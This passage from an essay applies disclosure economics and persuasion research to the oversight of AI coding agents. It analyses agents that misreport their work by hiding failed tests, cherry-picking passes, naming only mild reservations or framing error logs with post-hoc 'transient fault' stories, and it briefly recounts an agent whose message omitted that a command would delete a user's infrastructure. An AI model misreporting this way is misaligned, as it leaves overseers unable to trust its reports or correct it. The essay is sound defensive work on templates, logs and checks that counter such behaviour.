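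The rule would also have protected Grigorev. His agent never said that the command would remove only the duplicates, so the worst case consistent with its message was that the command would delete everything Terraform had created for him, including the course platform.

One objection is that a skeptical reading of silence can be implausible. Gieczewski and Titova (2026), in *Coalition-Proof Disclosure*, imagine an incumbent politician who knows whether a left-wing or a right-wing challenger would suit the voters better. Voters would replace him if they knew which, but keep him if they were unsure, so he wants to stay silent in either case. Yet in one equilibrium, voters take his silence as a sign that, say, the left-wing challenger is better, and he always loses. Nothing justifies this reading, because he has the same reason to be silent whichever challenger is better.

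Gieczewski and Titova therefore reject an equilibrium if a group of agents could all benefit by announcing a joint change of plan, provided the overseer correctly understood who would join. In the graded example, the full-information equilibrium passes this test. Agents with proposals between 0.4 and 0.7 would like to join agents with better proposals, but those agents already have approval and nothing to gain. The equilibrium built on "at least 0.4" also passes, so the test rules out neither, and the overseer still needs her announcement.

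If the overseer applied the rule too literally, she would throw away useful evidence. The automated test in the two-state example lets some harmful proposals through, so the worst case consistent with a pass is a harmful proposal. She would therefore approve nothing and lose the 0.1 per proposal that the test is worth to her. She should be skeptical about what the agent chose to leave out, not about what nobody could have proved. If a pass is the strongest evidence any agent could offer, she can judge it by the average quality of the proposals that pass.

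Proof that is hard to produce is a more serious problem, because the rule then rejects good proposals. Suppose that some agents with proposals above 0.7 cannot prove it, but any agent can easily prove whether its proposal is above 0.5. Approving everything above 0.5 gains the overseer 0.025 per proposal, while a bar of 0.7 would gain her 0.045 if every agent above it could prove it. If the unprovable proposals are spread evenly among those above 0.7, the stricter bar is better as long as it rejects fewer than four in nine of the proposals above 0.7. Often she can also refuse, ask for the missing proof and let the agent try again, in which case a good proposal is delayed rather than lost.

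She will also be tempted to relent. Suppose the agent has not yet adapted to the rule and says "at least 0.5" for every proposal above 0.5. By refusing these proposals, she forgoes the 0.025 she could have gained on each. Once the agent learns to prove more, she gains 0.02 more per proposal than if she had accepted the vaguer statement, so recovering the loss takes 1.25 times as long as the agent took to learn. If she relents, the agent may learn that too and move to "at least 0.45", and eventually to 0.4, where she gains nothing. Software can remove the temptation by returning any request that lacks the required proof before she sees it.

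### When a binding promise adds nothing

The announced rule works by steering both sides to an equilibrium that was already available. An overseer who could bind herself might also promise responses that she would later regret. *Evidence Games* (Hart, Kremer and Perry, 2015) considers an agent who holds some pieces of evidence and can show all or only some of them. It shows that in a wide class of cases the overseer would gain nothing from such promises.

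In their main example, a dean wants to set a professor's salary as close as possible to the professor's value. Half of professors have no evidence and are worth 60. A quarter can prove good news and are worth 90. The remaining quarter have bad news, such as a rejected paper, and are worth 30. Professors with good news show it and receive 90. Those with bad news stay silent, as do those with no evidence, so the dean pays both groups 50, the average value of all the silent professors.

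To get professors to reveal bad news, he would have to promise to pay more for it than for silence. But professors with bad news are worth less than those with no evidence, so he would be paying the less valuable group more. He does better to pay both groups the same, as he already does without a promise. If he promised not to hold silence against anyone, he would pay 60 for it, which would raise his average squared error from 150 to 225. Hart and colleagues apply the same reasoning to courts and conclude that judges and juries should be free to draw adverse inferences from a defendant's silence.

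The result depends on all professors wanting as much money as possible. In a variation with only two types, equally likely, professors with no evidence still want as much as possible, but those with bad news want a salary close to 50, because a higher one would bring duties they dislike. The dean can promise 75 for silence and 30 for bad news, and professors with bad news will reveal it because they prefer 30 to 75. He needs a binding promise here because, once he knew that silence came only from professors worth 60, he would want to pay them 60 instead.

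Hart and colleagues also assume that agents are truth-leaning, meaning they tell the whole truth if they would do no better by telling part of it. In the graded example, this is enough to remove the bad equilibrium. An agent with a quality of 0.9 gets approval whether it says "at least 0.4" or proves 0.9, so even a tiny preference for the full statement makes it prove 0.9. Once the agents with the best proposals prove their exact quality, the proposals still described as "at least 0.4" are no longer good enough to approve. A developer might create a preference for full statements with a training bonus for precision. The bonus can be small because it only has to break a tie.

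A small bonus does much less to get bad news disclosed. Jiang (2020), in *Equilibrium Refinement in Finite Evidence Games*, considers an aircraft manufacturer seeking approval from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Half of all designs are good. A manufacturer with a bad design has evidence of a fault two-thirds of the time, which it can show or hide. A good design produces no evidence. The FAA gains 1 from approving a good design and loses 2 from approving a bad one, so it approves only when it is at least two-thirds confident that the design is good.

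If manufacturers hide every fault, the FAA is only 50% confident in a design with no reported faults and rejects them all. If they reported every fault they knew of, it would be 75% confident in the rest and would gain one-sixth per design by approving those. With a tiny reward for disclosure, manufacturers report three-quarters of known faults. The FAA is then two-thirds confident in designs with no reported faults, approves them with an equally tiny probability, and still gains nothing on average. Manufacturers would report every known fault only if the reward were worth as much to them as approval.

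Jiang also considers a manufacturer that is slightly unsure how lenient the regulator is. Any increase in the regulator's confidence then improves the chance of approval, so the manufacturer always hides its bad evidence. The same uncertainty gives an agent with good evidence a reason to show all of it. If the agent in the graded example thought the threshold might be as high as 0.8, proving "at least 0.4" would no longer guarantee approval, so agents with the best proposals would prove more. An overseer can therefore announce that she reads statements skeptically without revealing her exact threshold.

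### When full disclosure leaves the agent with nothing

Sometimes even the best-placed agent gains nothing by proving its position, because the overseer will use the information to leave it with no surplus. The main example in *From Design to Disclosure* (Ali, Kleiner and Zhang, 2024) is a buyer who can prove how much a product is worth to her. If she does, the seller charges exactly that amount.

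An overseer who funds an agent's work can have the same effect. Suppose a job is worth 1 to the overseer, and only the agent knows its cost, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. She grants a sum, the job runs if the sum covers the cost, and the agent benefits from whatever is left over. If she knew the cost, she would grant exactly that, and the agent would have nothing left.

With no information, the overseer's best grant is 0.5. The job then runs half the time, and on average she gains 0.25 and the agent keeps 0.125. If the agent proves only whether the cost is above or below 0.5, she grants 0.5 for the cheaper jobs and 0.75 for the others. Her average gain rises to 0.31 and the agent's to 0.16. Full information would raise her average gain to 0.5, but the agent has no reason to say more, so this vague report is an equilibrium.

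Many other reports are possible too. Ali and colleagues prove that when the agent chooses what to disclose, almost any pair of average gains that the agent and overseer could get under some policy for informing the overseer can also occur in equilibrium. The proof requires that the agent never gains by revealing everything, that every statement has a worst reading, and that small changes in the overseer's beliefs do not change her decisions too much. In the funding example, the agent's average gain could be anywhere from 0 to 0.25.

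A skeptical reading is less effective here. Suppose the overseer takes every vague statement to mean the lowest possible cost and grants only that amount. An agent with a higher cost cannot do the job and gets nothing, but it would also have had nothing left over if it had proved its cost. It therefore has no reason to be precise, and the overseer may lose jobs that were worth doing.

She can fix this by leaving the agent a small margin. If she promises to grant the proven cost plus 0.05 for costs up to 0.95, and nothing for a vague statement, the agent gains by proving its exact cost. She then gets 0.45 per job out of a possible 0.5. Unlike the approval rule, this promise has to be binding, because once she has seen the proof she would rather grant only the cost.

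## Short summaries and the choice of what to leave out

An overseer can treat an omission as bad news only if the agent had room to include the missing information, and in a short summary it has to leave most things out. If a coding agent has edited 40 files and its overseer will read five lines, most of the edits go unmentioned whether the change is safe or harmful. An overseer who assumed the worst about every unmentioned edit would reject every such change, but if she drew no conclusions from omissions, the agent could fill the five lines with whatever looked best. To interpret an omission, she has to know how the agent chose what to include.

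### Three passes out of how many?

In the two-state example, 70% of proposals are safe, and the overseer needs to be 80% sure a proposal is safe before she approves it. Suppose her evidence now comes from automated tests. A safe change passes each test with probability 0.9 and a harmful one with probability 0.5, independently of the other tests. The summary has room for three results, and it lists three passes.

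If the agent ran only three tests, a summary reporting that all three passed is good evidence of safety. A safe change passes all three with probability 0.73 and a harmful one with probability 0.125. Out of 1,000 proposals, about 510 safe ones and 38 harmful ones would produce this summary, so the overseer's belief in safety rises to 93% and she approves.

Now suppose the agent ran ten tests and picked three passes to report. Any change that passes at least three tests can produce the same summary. Nearly every safe change passes that many, but so do about 95% of harmful ones. The overseer's belief that the change is safe rises only to 71%, so she should reject it. If she assumed the agent had run only three tests and approved, she would lose an average of 0.43 per proposal, almost as much as the 0.5 she would lose by approving everything.

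All three reported passes are true in both cases, and an overseer who looked them up in the test log would confirm them. The table shows how their value falls as the agent runs more tests, assuming she knows how many it ran.

| Tests run | Belief in safety after three reported passes | Overseer's gain per proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 93% | 0.36 |
| 4 | 88% | 0.29 |
| 5 | 82% | 0.09 |
| 6 | 78% | 0 (she rejects) |
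| 10 | 71% | 0 (she rejects) |

If the overseer saw all ten results, she would approve changes that passed at least eight, and gain 0.59 out of a possible 0.7. She loses this gain because the agent chooses which three to show, not because it runs extra tests. She therefore needs to be able to check both the items in a summary and the rule the agent used to select them, including how many tests it ran.

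If the overseer can't see how many tests the agent ran, she has to interpret the summary using the number she expects. The agent then gains from running more tests than she expects, and if tests are easy to run, she should expect many. An agent that ran only three can't prove it, and she rejects its safe proposals along with the rest.

Lawyers face a similar difficulty with documents and witnesses. Bull and Watson (2018), in *Statistical Evidence and the Problem of Robust Litigation*, study a litigant who has private information and may hold hard evidence. They find that the evidence may mislead a court if the litigant's private information is strong compared with what the evidence indicates at face value. An AI agent that has spent an hour inside a codebase is usually in this position. If its summary includes three test results, it knows far more than the overseer can learn from them, and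 its choice of those three may depend mostly on things the overseer can't see.

### An agent that may have found nothing

Sometimes an agent leaves out a fact because it never learned it. The accounting researcher Ronald Dye modelled this in 1985, and Woon-Oh Jung and Young Kwon developed the model in 1988. The model describes a company manager who may or may not have news about the company's value, but it also applies to the earlier example in which the overseer gives each proposal a budget equal to the quality she expects.

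Suppose quality is again equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. With probability p, the agent has evidence of the exact quality and can show it or hide it. Otherwise it has no evidence and can't prove that it has none. An agent with a poor proposal can therefore hide its evidence and look like an agent that has none.

In equilibrium, agents with evidence hide any quality below some cutoff x. An agent exactly at the cutoff must do equally well either way, so the budget for silence must also be x. Two groups stay silent: a share 1 − p of agents with no evidence, whose proposals average 0.5, and a share px with bad evidence, whose proposals average x/2. Setting the average quality of all these proposals equal to x gives

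x = (√(1 − p) − (1 − p)) / p.

If half of agents have evidence of quality, those agents hide it when the quality is below about 0.41. The cutoff falls to 0.24 if 90% have evidence, and it is still 0.09 at 99%. Agents disclose all their evidence only when the overseer is certain that they have it.

At p = 0.9, about 32% of agents stay silent, and more than two-thirds of those are hiding a result. The rest are honest, but their proposals, worth 0.5 on average, receive a budget of 0.24. With a log of the checks each agent ran, the overseer could tell the two groups apart. If an agent had run a check but left the result out of its summary, she could assume the worst. If it had never run the check, she could give the proposal the average budget or ask the agent to run it.

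A cruder approach is to give the agent less precise evidence, so that it has less to hide. *Strategic Withholding and Imprecision in Asset Measurement*, by Bertomeu, Cheynel and Cianciaruso, examines this approach for companies, using the framework of Dye and of Jung and Kwon. Less precise measurement can reduce withholding, but it never raises the firm's value if the only friction is doubt about whether the manager is informed. An overseer would likewise have little reason to make an agent's tests less precise just so that it withholds less.

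### How much choice to allow

If the agent can report only some of what it knows, the overseer could let it choose what to report or decide that herself. *The Optimal Amount of Discretion to Allow in Disclosure* (Fishman and Hagerty, 1990) shows that rules limiting the choice can make disclosures more informative and so improve decisions, but only in some circumstances.

The testing example shows why the circumstances matter. Suppose the summary has room for only one result. With the tests described so far, a pass on a test named in advance raises the overseer's belief to 81%, just enough for approval. If the agent can instead choose which of ten results to report, almost every change will have at least one pass, so the overseer learns almost nothing from a reported pass and should insist on the named test.

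A much more demanding test might be one that a safe change passes 30% of the time and a harmful one only 1% of the time. If the agent runs one such test, the overseer approves after a pass but rejects the many safe changes that fail. If the agent runs ten and chooses which result to report, it will have a pass to report for nearly every safe change and for fewer than one in ten harmful ones.

| Tests the agent can pick from | Gain with ordinary tests | Gain with demanding tests |
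|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.57 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 |

For the demanding test, the best number to allow is nine. With 88 or more tests, so many harmful changes pass by luck that she should reject every proposal. *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) extends a result of Fishman and Hagerty's to show that a report becomes uninformative as the pool of evidence grows, whenever the number of reported items stays fixed and every result is possible in both states. This happens because a sender with a bad case can almost always find enough top results to fill the report.

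Graded scores can behave differently, because a score may have no ceiling. *Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2021) compares a random measurement with the highest of several. Suppose an agent benchmarks its change ten times and reports the best score, and each score is the true quality plus normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. The best of ten scores is on average 1.54 too high, but its standard deviation is only 0.59. An overseer who knows that it is the best of ten can subtract 1.54 and get a more precise measure than a single random run would give.

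With exponential noise, which produces extreme high values more often, the standard deviation of the best score is 1.24, so selection makes the measure less precise. Di Tillio and colleagues attribute the difference to the upper tail of the noise. When very high values are rare, the best scores cluster, and with normal noise the true quality can be inferred exactly from them as the number of runs grows without limit. If the tail is thick enough, the best score mostly reflects luck in the luckiest run.

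This result helps explain exams that let candidates choose their subject. In the French *agrégation*, a competitive exam for teachers, candidates draw two subjects at random and pick the one they prefer. Depending on how performance varies, the examiner can learn more from the better of two performances than from a random one.

This result holds only if the overseer knows how many times the agent ran its benchmark. If she thinks the best of ten runs was the only one, she will overrate the change by one and a half standard deviations. Di Tillio and colleagues also consider a sender who secretly decides how many measurements to take, and in equilibrium the evaluator correctly infers the number from what measurements cost the sender. To do the same, a real overseer would have to know what an extra run costs the agent and how much weight it puts on approval. The average of all ten runs would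 have a standard deviation of 0.32, so the best score is a poor substitute for a short summary of all the runs.

### How people read what a summary leaves out

These calculations assume an overseer who corrects for selection, but people in laboratory experiments do so only partly. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), senders in a simple game decided whether to reveal private information to receivers. Senders revealed good news and withheld bad news. How much they withheld depended closely on what they believed receivers would do, and on average these beliefs were accurate. Many receivers were not skeptical enough about what senders had withheld, at least when they did not get repeated feedback. Overseers of AI agents rarely get such feedback, since they may never discover an omission that causes no visible damage.

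In *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning*, a related experiment, senders could disclose two attributes instead of one. They revealed more unfavourable information because they expected receivers to be suspicious of anyone who disclosed only one. Receivers, however, did not become more suspicious. An overseer may similarly fail to notice that a report gives test results but omits deleted files.

Neither of these games requires the sender to leave anything out. Farina and colleagues ran an experiment that did, with 414 students at Columbia and New York University. In each round, an urn was equally likely to be red or yellow and held balls marked A, B, C or D. In a red urn, 45% of balls were A and 10% were D, and in a yellow urn these shares were reversed. The sender saw the urn's colour and the letters on several balls drawn from it, and could show the receiver at most one of those balls in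 some sessions and at most three in others. The receiver then stated how likely the urn was to be red, and the sender's pay rose with that number.

The researchers had the sender draw either 10 balls, 50 balls, or only as many as could be shown, and both players knew the number. They played 30 rounds, and after each round both players saw everything, including the balls the sender had kept back. The results come from the last 15 rounds, when players had experience with the game.

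When senders could show every ball, they showed only about two-thirds of them, often hiding the bad ones. With 10 or 50 balls to choose from, they filled at least 95% of the available places, usually with the best letters they had. These messages therefore looked complete, and a rule against leaving places blank would have changed almost nothing.

Receivers discounted a good letter when the sender had more balls to choose from, but not by enough. After a single A, their average guess that the urn was red was 82% if the sender had drawn one ball and 64% if the sender had drawn 50. A yellow urn produces at least one A in 50 draws 99.5% of the time, so if every sender had shown the best ball available, an A from 50 draws would have meant almost nothing and the guess should have stayed near 50%. Some senders didn't show their best ball, so the correct guess was somewhat higher, but receivers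 still overestimated. For messages with equally good letters, receivers lowered their guesses by 64% to 80% of the amount they should have when senders had more balls to choose from.

The next table gives the correlation between the urn's colour and the receiver's guess when senders could show three balls. A correlation of 1 would mean receivers always learned the colour, and 0 would mean they learned nothing. The middle column gives the correlation that would result if receivers perfectly interpreted the messages senders actually sent.

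| Balls drawn | Theory | Perfect reader | Actual receivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| 50 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.15 |

With 50 balls, the messages contained more information than the theory predicts, and receivers used less than half of it. The extra information came largely from a minority of senders whom the researchers call deception-averse. They showed their best letters when the urn was red, but held back letters that would have misled the receiver when it was yellow. In the sessions with 50 balls and three places, 17% of senders behaved this way and earned about 51 points a round, compared with 65 for those who always showed their best letters. Training that rewards approval would discourage this restraint.

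Receivers in this experiment knew how much evidence the sender had, and they saw the omitted items after every round. Overseers often lack this information, and without it they may well correct less for what an agent's summary leaves out.

### Highlights for readers who take them at face value

How a summary should be written depends on how people read it, even when the writer means well. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making* (Guo and Spiess, 2026) models an algorithm that sees every feature of a case and shows a person a few of them. The algorithm's designer and the person want the same outcome. A naive reader learns only from the features shown, while a sophisticated reader also knows the selection rule and learns from the choice of features.

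Suppose a tool displays a change's date if the change is safe and its author if it is harmful. A sophisticated reader can tell from which item appears whether the change is safe, but a naive reader learns nothing useful from either. Guo and Spiess prove that the best rule for sophisticated readers can perform arbitrarily badly with naive ones. That rule can also be intractable to compute, while the best rule for naive readers is tractable if the number of features is fixed. They therefore recommend designing for the naive reader.

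A simulation based on about 1,500 homes around Minneapolis and St. Paul tested simple rules. Choosing up to ten features separately for each home cut the reader's loss by more than half compared with always showing the same ones. It even did better than showing all 43 features other than price. Some true facts pull a naive reader's estimate the wrong way for a particular home, and the algorithm could leave those out.

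This is an argument against a fixed list of items, but it depends on the designer and the reader sharing a goal. An algorithm that can leave out misleading facts can just as easily leave out worrying ones. Guo and Spiess acknowledge that a designer with other aims could deceive readers by choosing which accurate features to show. If the agent seeking approval also picks the highlights, the overseer has good reason to prefer a fixed list she knows, even if the summary is somewhat less relevant.

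### Fixing the template before the proposal

The most direct fix is for the overseer to write a template before she knows what the agent will propose. If the template names three tests and requires all three results, three passes again mean 93%. In Grigorev's case, a template could have required the summary to list every resource the command would delete and every file the agent had replaced since the last approval. Either list would have given him a chance to notice the danger.

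A template has no entry for a risk its author didn't foresee, and it may leave out useful evidence that the agent could have chosen. In the urn experiment, a perfect reader would have learned more from three balls picked from ten than from three unselected ones, with a correlation of 0.82 instead of 0.73. A sensible compromise is to keep the required entries and add a space where the agent can write what it likes, with the overseer treating what appears there as selected evidence.

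The agent can also adapt to tests it knows about. If it could adjust harmful changes until they passed each named test with probability 0.8 instead of 0.5, three passes would raise her belief only to 77%, below her threshold. She can prevent this by having a program draw three tests at random from a larger set after the agent submits its change. As long as the agent can't prepare for the whole set, three passes are as strong evidence as before.

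Software can send back incomplete templates, just as it can send back requests without the required proof, so the overseer doesn't have to notice what is missing.

### Counting the tests

Adding a count takes little space and can restore most of the information lost by reporting only some results. An overseer who knows that the agent ran ten tests can see that three reported passes mean little. Reporting that eight of the ten passed is more useful still. Because the tests in the example are equally informative, that count gives the overseer as much information as the full list of results.

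Real tests differ in importance, so a total can hide the failure that matters. Nine passes on formatting and one failure on data deletion give a 90% pass rate. Farina and colleagues make the same point about compressed formats such as nutrition labels and bond ratings, which lose information and need their own verification.

The count also has to come from the software that runs the tests. An agent that writes its own count could leave out runs in a separate copy of the code, or rerun an unreliable test until it passed and count only the last attempt. The overseer needs the results for the final version, with repeated runs of the same test shown separately. A log of every run since the task began would also include failures the agent has since fixed, which could make honest debugging look like concealment.

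### Requiring the strongest reason against

The overseer can also require the agent to state the strongest reason for rejecting its proposal. This turns some omissions into false statements. For example, an agent that saw a test fail and writes "no known problems" has made a claim that the log contradicts.

The agent can also benefit if the requirement works. Suppose it knows of the danger in two-thirds of harmful proposals and can't avoid reporting it. Out of 100 proposals, the overseer rejects the 20 with a reported danger. Of the other 80, 70 are safe and 10 are harmful, so she is 87.5% confident in each and approves them all. She gains 0.3 per proposal, and the agent gets 80 approvals instead of none. The agent needs to know of the danger in at least five of every twelve harmful proposals, or her confidence in those without a reported danger will still fall short of her threshold. *Verifiable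 disclosure* (Cianciaruso and Bertomeu, 2017) shows more generally that a rule requiring senders to disclose unfavourable information can raise the sender's own expected payoff.

Asking for the "strongest" reservation leaves the agent to decide which one that is. An agent with several reservations can report a mild one, such as ten minutes of downtime, and omit the serious one. Safe proposals have mild drawbacks too, so the overseer can't tell from the summary that anything is missing. This is the selection problem again, with the agent now picking the least damaging reservation.

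Penalizing the agent later for what it left out may help, depending on how the penalty is designed. *Optimal Disclosure Decisions When There are Penalties for Nondisclosure* (Dye, 2015) models a seller who owes buyers damages if they discover that he hid an estimate he knew before the sale. Buyers who expect damages will pay more to a silent seller, which can partly defeat the purpose of the damages. Lowering the agent's training score avoids this side effect, because the overseer receives nothing from the penalty and so has no reason to be more lenient.

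The overseer can also replace part of the open question with narrower ones about which tests failed, which files the agent deleted or replaced, and which instructions it did not follow. A program can check the first two answers against the log before she reads them. The open question is still useful for doubts that a log doesn't record, provided that, as with confessions, a rejection based on the answer doesn't count against the agent in training.

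## Framing when no fact is missing

An agent can complete every entry in a template, count its tests and report its doubts, and its framing can still influence how the overseer interprets the summary. Framing differs from omission because its effect would remain even if the overseer had every fact in the record. *Framing Matters* (2026) calls this fact-preserving framing and argues that research on language models often confuses it with changes to the facts.

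### Two readings of one log

*Using Models to Persuade* (Schwartzstein and Sunderam, 2021) studies an audience that has the data but needs help interpreting it. A persuader offers an interpretation, which specifies how probable the data would be in each possible state of the world. The audience adopts this interpretation if it makes the data at least as probable as the audience's own interpretation does, and then updates its beliefs as if the adopted interpretation were true.

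Their leading example is an investor who looks at an entrepreneur's past failures and successes, but the same reasoning applies to an error log. Suppose a coding agent has tried a change eight times. The first three runs failed and the last five passed. The overseer has the whole log, and she again approves only if she is at least 80% sure that the next run will pass. Before she saw the log, she considered every pass rate between 0 and 1 equally likely.

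She assumes that the change causes failures at a constant rate. By the standard formula, the chance that the next run passes is then (5 + 1)/(8 + 2), or 60%, so she rejects the change. The agent, however, describes the failures as "a transient fault, now fixed". She could check this if it meant that someone had repaired something. But suppose it means only that the pass rate changed after the third run, so the early failures no longer matter. The chance of a pass is then (5 + 1)/(5 + 2), or 86%, and she approves.

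She adopts the agent's reading because it fits the log better. This exact sequence had a probability of 1 in 504 with a constant pass rate and 1 in 24 with a change after the third run, which is 21 times as high. But the pass rate may still have been constant. If it was, anyone describing the log accurately has to attribute part of the sequence to chance, while the agent can look at the log first and claim that something changed at the point where the results happened to shift.

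If a change really passes 60% of its runs, the overseer will approve it on her own reading of about 11% of eight-run logs. An agent that can place the break anywhere raises this to 25%. Whenever the last three runs pass, either she would have approved anyway or the agent can offer a reading that fits better than hers and brings her to 80%.

Schwartzstein and Sunderam find the same problem in *Good to Great*, a management book by Jim Collins. Collins selected 11 companies with 15 years of exceptional stock returns and looked for what had made them great. When he wrote the book, the data were eight times as likely if the companies' expected returns had jumped than if they had stayed constant. After nearly 20 more years of slightly below-average returns, the data were 25% less likely if expected returns had jumped than if they had stayed constant.

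### What limits a favourable reading

An interpretation that makes the data unsurprising can't also change beliefs very much. By Bayes' rule, the belief that a proposal is safe after seeing a log is the prior belief, times the probability of that log if the proposal is safe, divided by the log's overall probability. The probability of the log if the proposal is safe is at most 1, and the agent's reading must make the log at least as probable overall as the overseer's does. This gives a limit:

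highest belief the agent can induce = prior belief / probability of the log on the overseer's own reading

If the result is above 1, there is no limit. An overseer who starts at 70% and needs 80% is protected only if the log had a probability above 87.5% under her own reading. If she starts at 20%, any probability above 25% protects her. These figures assume that she will consider any interpretation, and she is harder to persuade if she rules some out.

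The limit gives little protection when the log is long and detailed, because such a log is improbable under almost any interpretation. Schwartzstein and Sunderam prove that additional evidence makes persuasion easier when it is open to interpretation, although enough evidence with only one possible reading eventually defeats a given attempt at persuasion. Letting the overseer check every fact therefore does not determine how she will interpret the facts, and a longer log may even help the agent mislead her.

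New evidence is more useful if both sides agree beforehand on what it would mean. In the example, the overseer could ask for a ninth run. If it failed, the agent's reading would give a pass rate of only 75%, and no other break point would do better. She could also require the agent's reading to fit ten times as well as hers, but the "transient fault" reading would meet that standard, and some true reports of transient faults would not. Schwartzstein and Sunderam likewise find that when receivers are more skeptical of biased persuaders, they respond less to all data and can still be misled.

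Asking for the agent's interpretation before the run would stop it choosing a break point afterwards. But Aina, in *Tailored Stories*, studies a persuader who doesn't know what the receiver will observe and can offer several interpretations in advance. An agent might say that a clean log would show the change is sound, and that errors would show the test environment is unreliable. The overseer would then have a favourable reading whatever happened, so she should accept only one interpretation.

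### Stories the overseer would like to believe

People may also prefer an interpretation because it lets them expect a better outcome. The economists Kfir Eliaz and Ran Spiegler proposed in 2020 that people fit causal stories to the data, then choose the one under which they expect the best outcome. *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (2026) illustrates the theory with masks in an epidemic. When cases are low, people may prefer to believe that masks make no difference, because they could then stop wearing them and stay safe. When cases are high, they may find it more attractive to believe that masks work, because they could then reduce cases with a little inconvenience. Conflicting causal stories can therefore coexist.

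These theories represent a story as a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. In *News Media as Suppliers of Narratives (and Information)* (2024), each false story omits at least one arrow that leads to the outcome. "The test environment is unreliable" similarly omits the arrow from the code change to the failures. An overseer with a deadline might prefer this story because it lets her release the change today, even if "the change causes failures" fits the log better. Schwartzstein and Sunderam's audience would choose the story that fits better. *Mental Models of Causal Structure* describes the accuracy of Eliaz and Spiegler's theory as contested, and notes that under one interpretation their assumption amounts to judging each choice by its best case. That seems to describe a hurried overseer better than a cautious one.

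Data can rule out some false stories, however appealing. In *Causal Persuasion* (2026), a sender reveals true data about selected variables to make a receiver believe that one thing causes another. If causation actually runs the other way, the sender can succeed only when the receiver's existing data fit both directions. For example, a log in which retries and timeouts rise together doesn't show which causes which, but running the program with retries switched off could. Because the sender chooses which variables to reveal, its deceptions combine framing with selection.

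### The objection from Bayesian reasoning

Framing would not affect a Bayesian overseer with a correct model of how logs arise, because words that add no facts would not change her calculation. In the error-log example, she might start with a 10% belief that the pass rate changed at some point, with every possible change point equally likely. A change at the agent's chosen point fits the log 21 times as well as a constant rate, but the average over all seven possible points fits only five times as well. She would put the chance of another pass at 68% and reject. Even if she had started at 50%, she would reach only 79%.

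This is the right way to treat an interpretation chosen after the fact, and a program could do the calculation. But the overseer has to know the possible readings and how plausible each one is before the agent suggests one. Schwartzstein and Sunderam assume that receivers can judge interpretations but can't generate them, which fairly describes an executive supervising a coding agent. They also point out that persuasion can help such a person, since even a slanted reading may improve her decision if she would otherwise ignore a log she can't interpret.

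Experiments suggest that real people are quite susceptible to this kind of framing. In *Narrative Persuasion*, Barron and Fries (2024) showed advisors and investors ten years of a fictional company's successes and failures. Everyone knew that the chief executive had changed once and that the chance of success was constant under each executive. The advisor gave the investor an account of when the change had happened and what the chance of success had been under each executive. Some advisors earned more if the investor was optimistic, some if the investor was pessimistic, and some if the investor was accurate. Investors didn't know which incentive their advisor had.

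In one treatment, advisors had the same information as investors, so they could influence investors only by interpreting it. Their stories still moved investors' beliefs in the direction that paid the advisor, and stories that fitted the record better were more persuasive. Advisors anticipated this and, in their stories, adjusted the date of the change and the old executive's record to support their claims about the new one. In another treatment, investors saw an advisor's story next to the true process and chose the advisor's 49% of the time, so they could barely tell the two apart. Barron and Fries also tried three ways of protecting investors, and none brought the average investor closer to the truth.

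If the overseer is a language model, even the choice of words may affect its decision. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026) gave models a choice between a safe option and a gamble, worded as either gains or losses, such as lives saved or lives lost. The models could open at most four of seven cards containing further information. With cards available, the rates of choosing the safe option under the two wordings were within 10 percentage points of each other in only 6 of 18 comparisons, and gaps of 28 to 66 points remained for two models. Since no model could open all seven cards, the experiment doesn't show how the models would choose with full information.

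In the same research, students who opened at most one card showed a 19-point gap, and there was no clear gap among those who opened more. However, the number of cards was up to each student, and the researchers never presented the same topic in both wordings, so the extra information may not have caused the difference.

### Spin in medical research

Medical researchers use "spin" for reporting that makes a treatment seem more beneficial than the results show. The SPIIN trial, which Isabelle Boutron and co-authors reported in *Impact of Spin in the Abstracts of Articles Reporting Results* (2014), tested the effect of spin on 300 clinicians. According to the trial's registration, reproduced in ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Impact of "Spin" on the Interpretation of Results of Randomized Trials*, the researchers took 30 cancer-trial abstracts that drew favourable conclusions although the main result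 was not statistically significant. They rewrote each one without the spin, kept it within 25 words of its original length, and hid the names of authors, journals and treatments.

Each clinician in SPIIN read one abstract and rated from 0 to 10 how likely the treatment was to benefit patients. The average was 3.6 with spin and 2.9 without, a difference of 0.71 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 1.35). Clinicians also rated the trials with spin as less rigorous, so they seem to have noticed weaknesses and still thought better of the treatment. But SPIIN did not hold the facts constant. The ASCO Post's *Abstract 'Spin' Affects Interpretation of Trial Outcome* lists incomplete reporting of the main result and missing safety data as examples of spin.

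Shinohara, Aoki and colleagues (2017), in *Influence of overstated abstract conclusions on clinicians*, came closer to isolating the effect of framing. They had 567 Japanese primary care physicians read an abstract with or without an overstated conclusion, and added the main results wherever the original had not reported them properly. The overstatement did not significantly change how beneficial physicians thought the treatment was, and they rated the overstated conclusions about one point less valid on a ten-point scale. This suggests that missing facts explain much of the effect in SPIIN, although this trial used only a handful of abstracts and tested a different group of doctors.

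Individual physicians varied a good deal around the averages. Tsujimoto, Aoki and colleagues (2019) reanalysed the trial in *Physician characteristics associated with proper assessment of overstated conclusions in research abstracts* and found that 44% of physicians who read an overstated conclusion still gave it at least 5 out of 10 for validity. Those who had led clinical research were better at marking down overstated conclusions but also more likely to mark down sound ones.

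Spin had a larger effect on patients and caregivers. Boutron, Haneef and colleagues (2019), in *Three randomized controlled trials evaluating the impact of "spin" in health news*, gave 900 people a news story with or without spin. Spin raised their ratings of a treatment's likely benefit by 1.7 points for stories about laboratory and animal studies, 1.8 for early trials in people and 2.3 for later randomized trials. The versions without spin also gave readers more facts, because they carried added warnings, for example that fewer than 1% of drugs tested on animals or cells win approval for patients.

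Warnings alone may not have much effect, though. In *Impact of adding a limitations section to abstracts of systematic reviews*, readers rated their confidence in the results at 4.4 out of 10 when the abstract had a limitations section and 4.6 when it didn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### Slant in AI-written summaries

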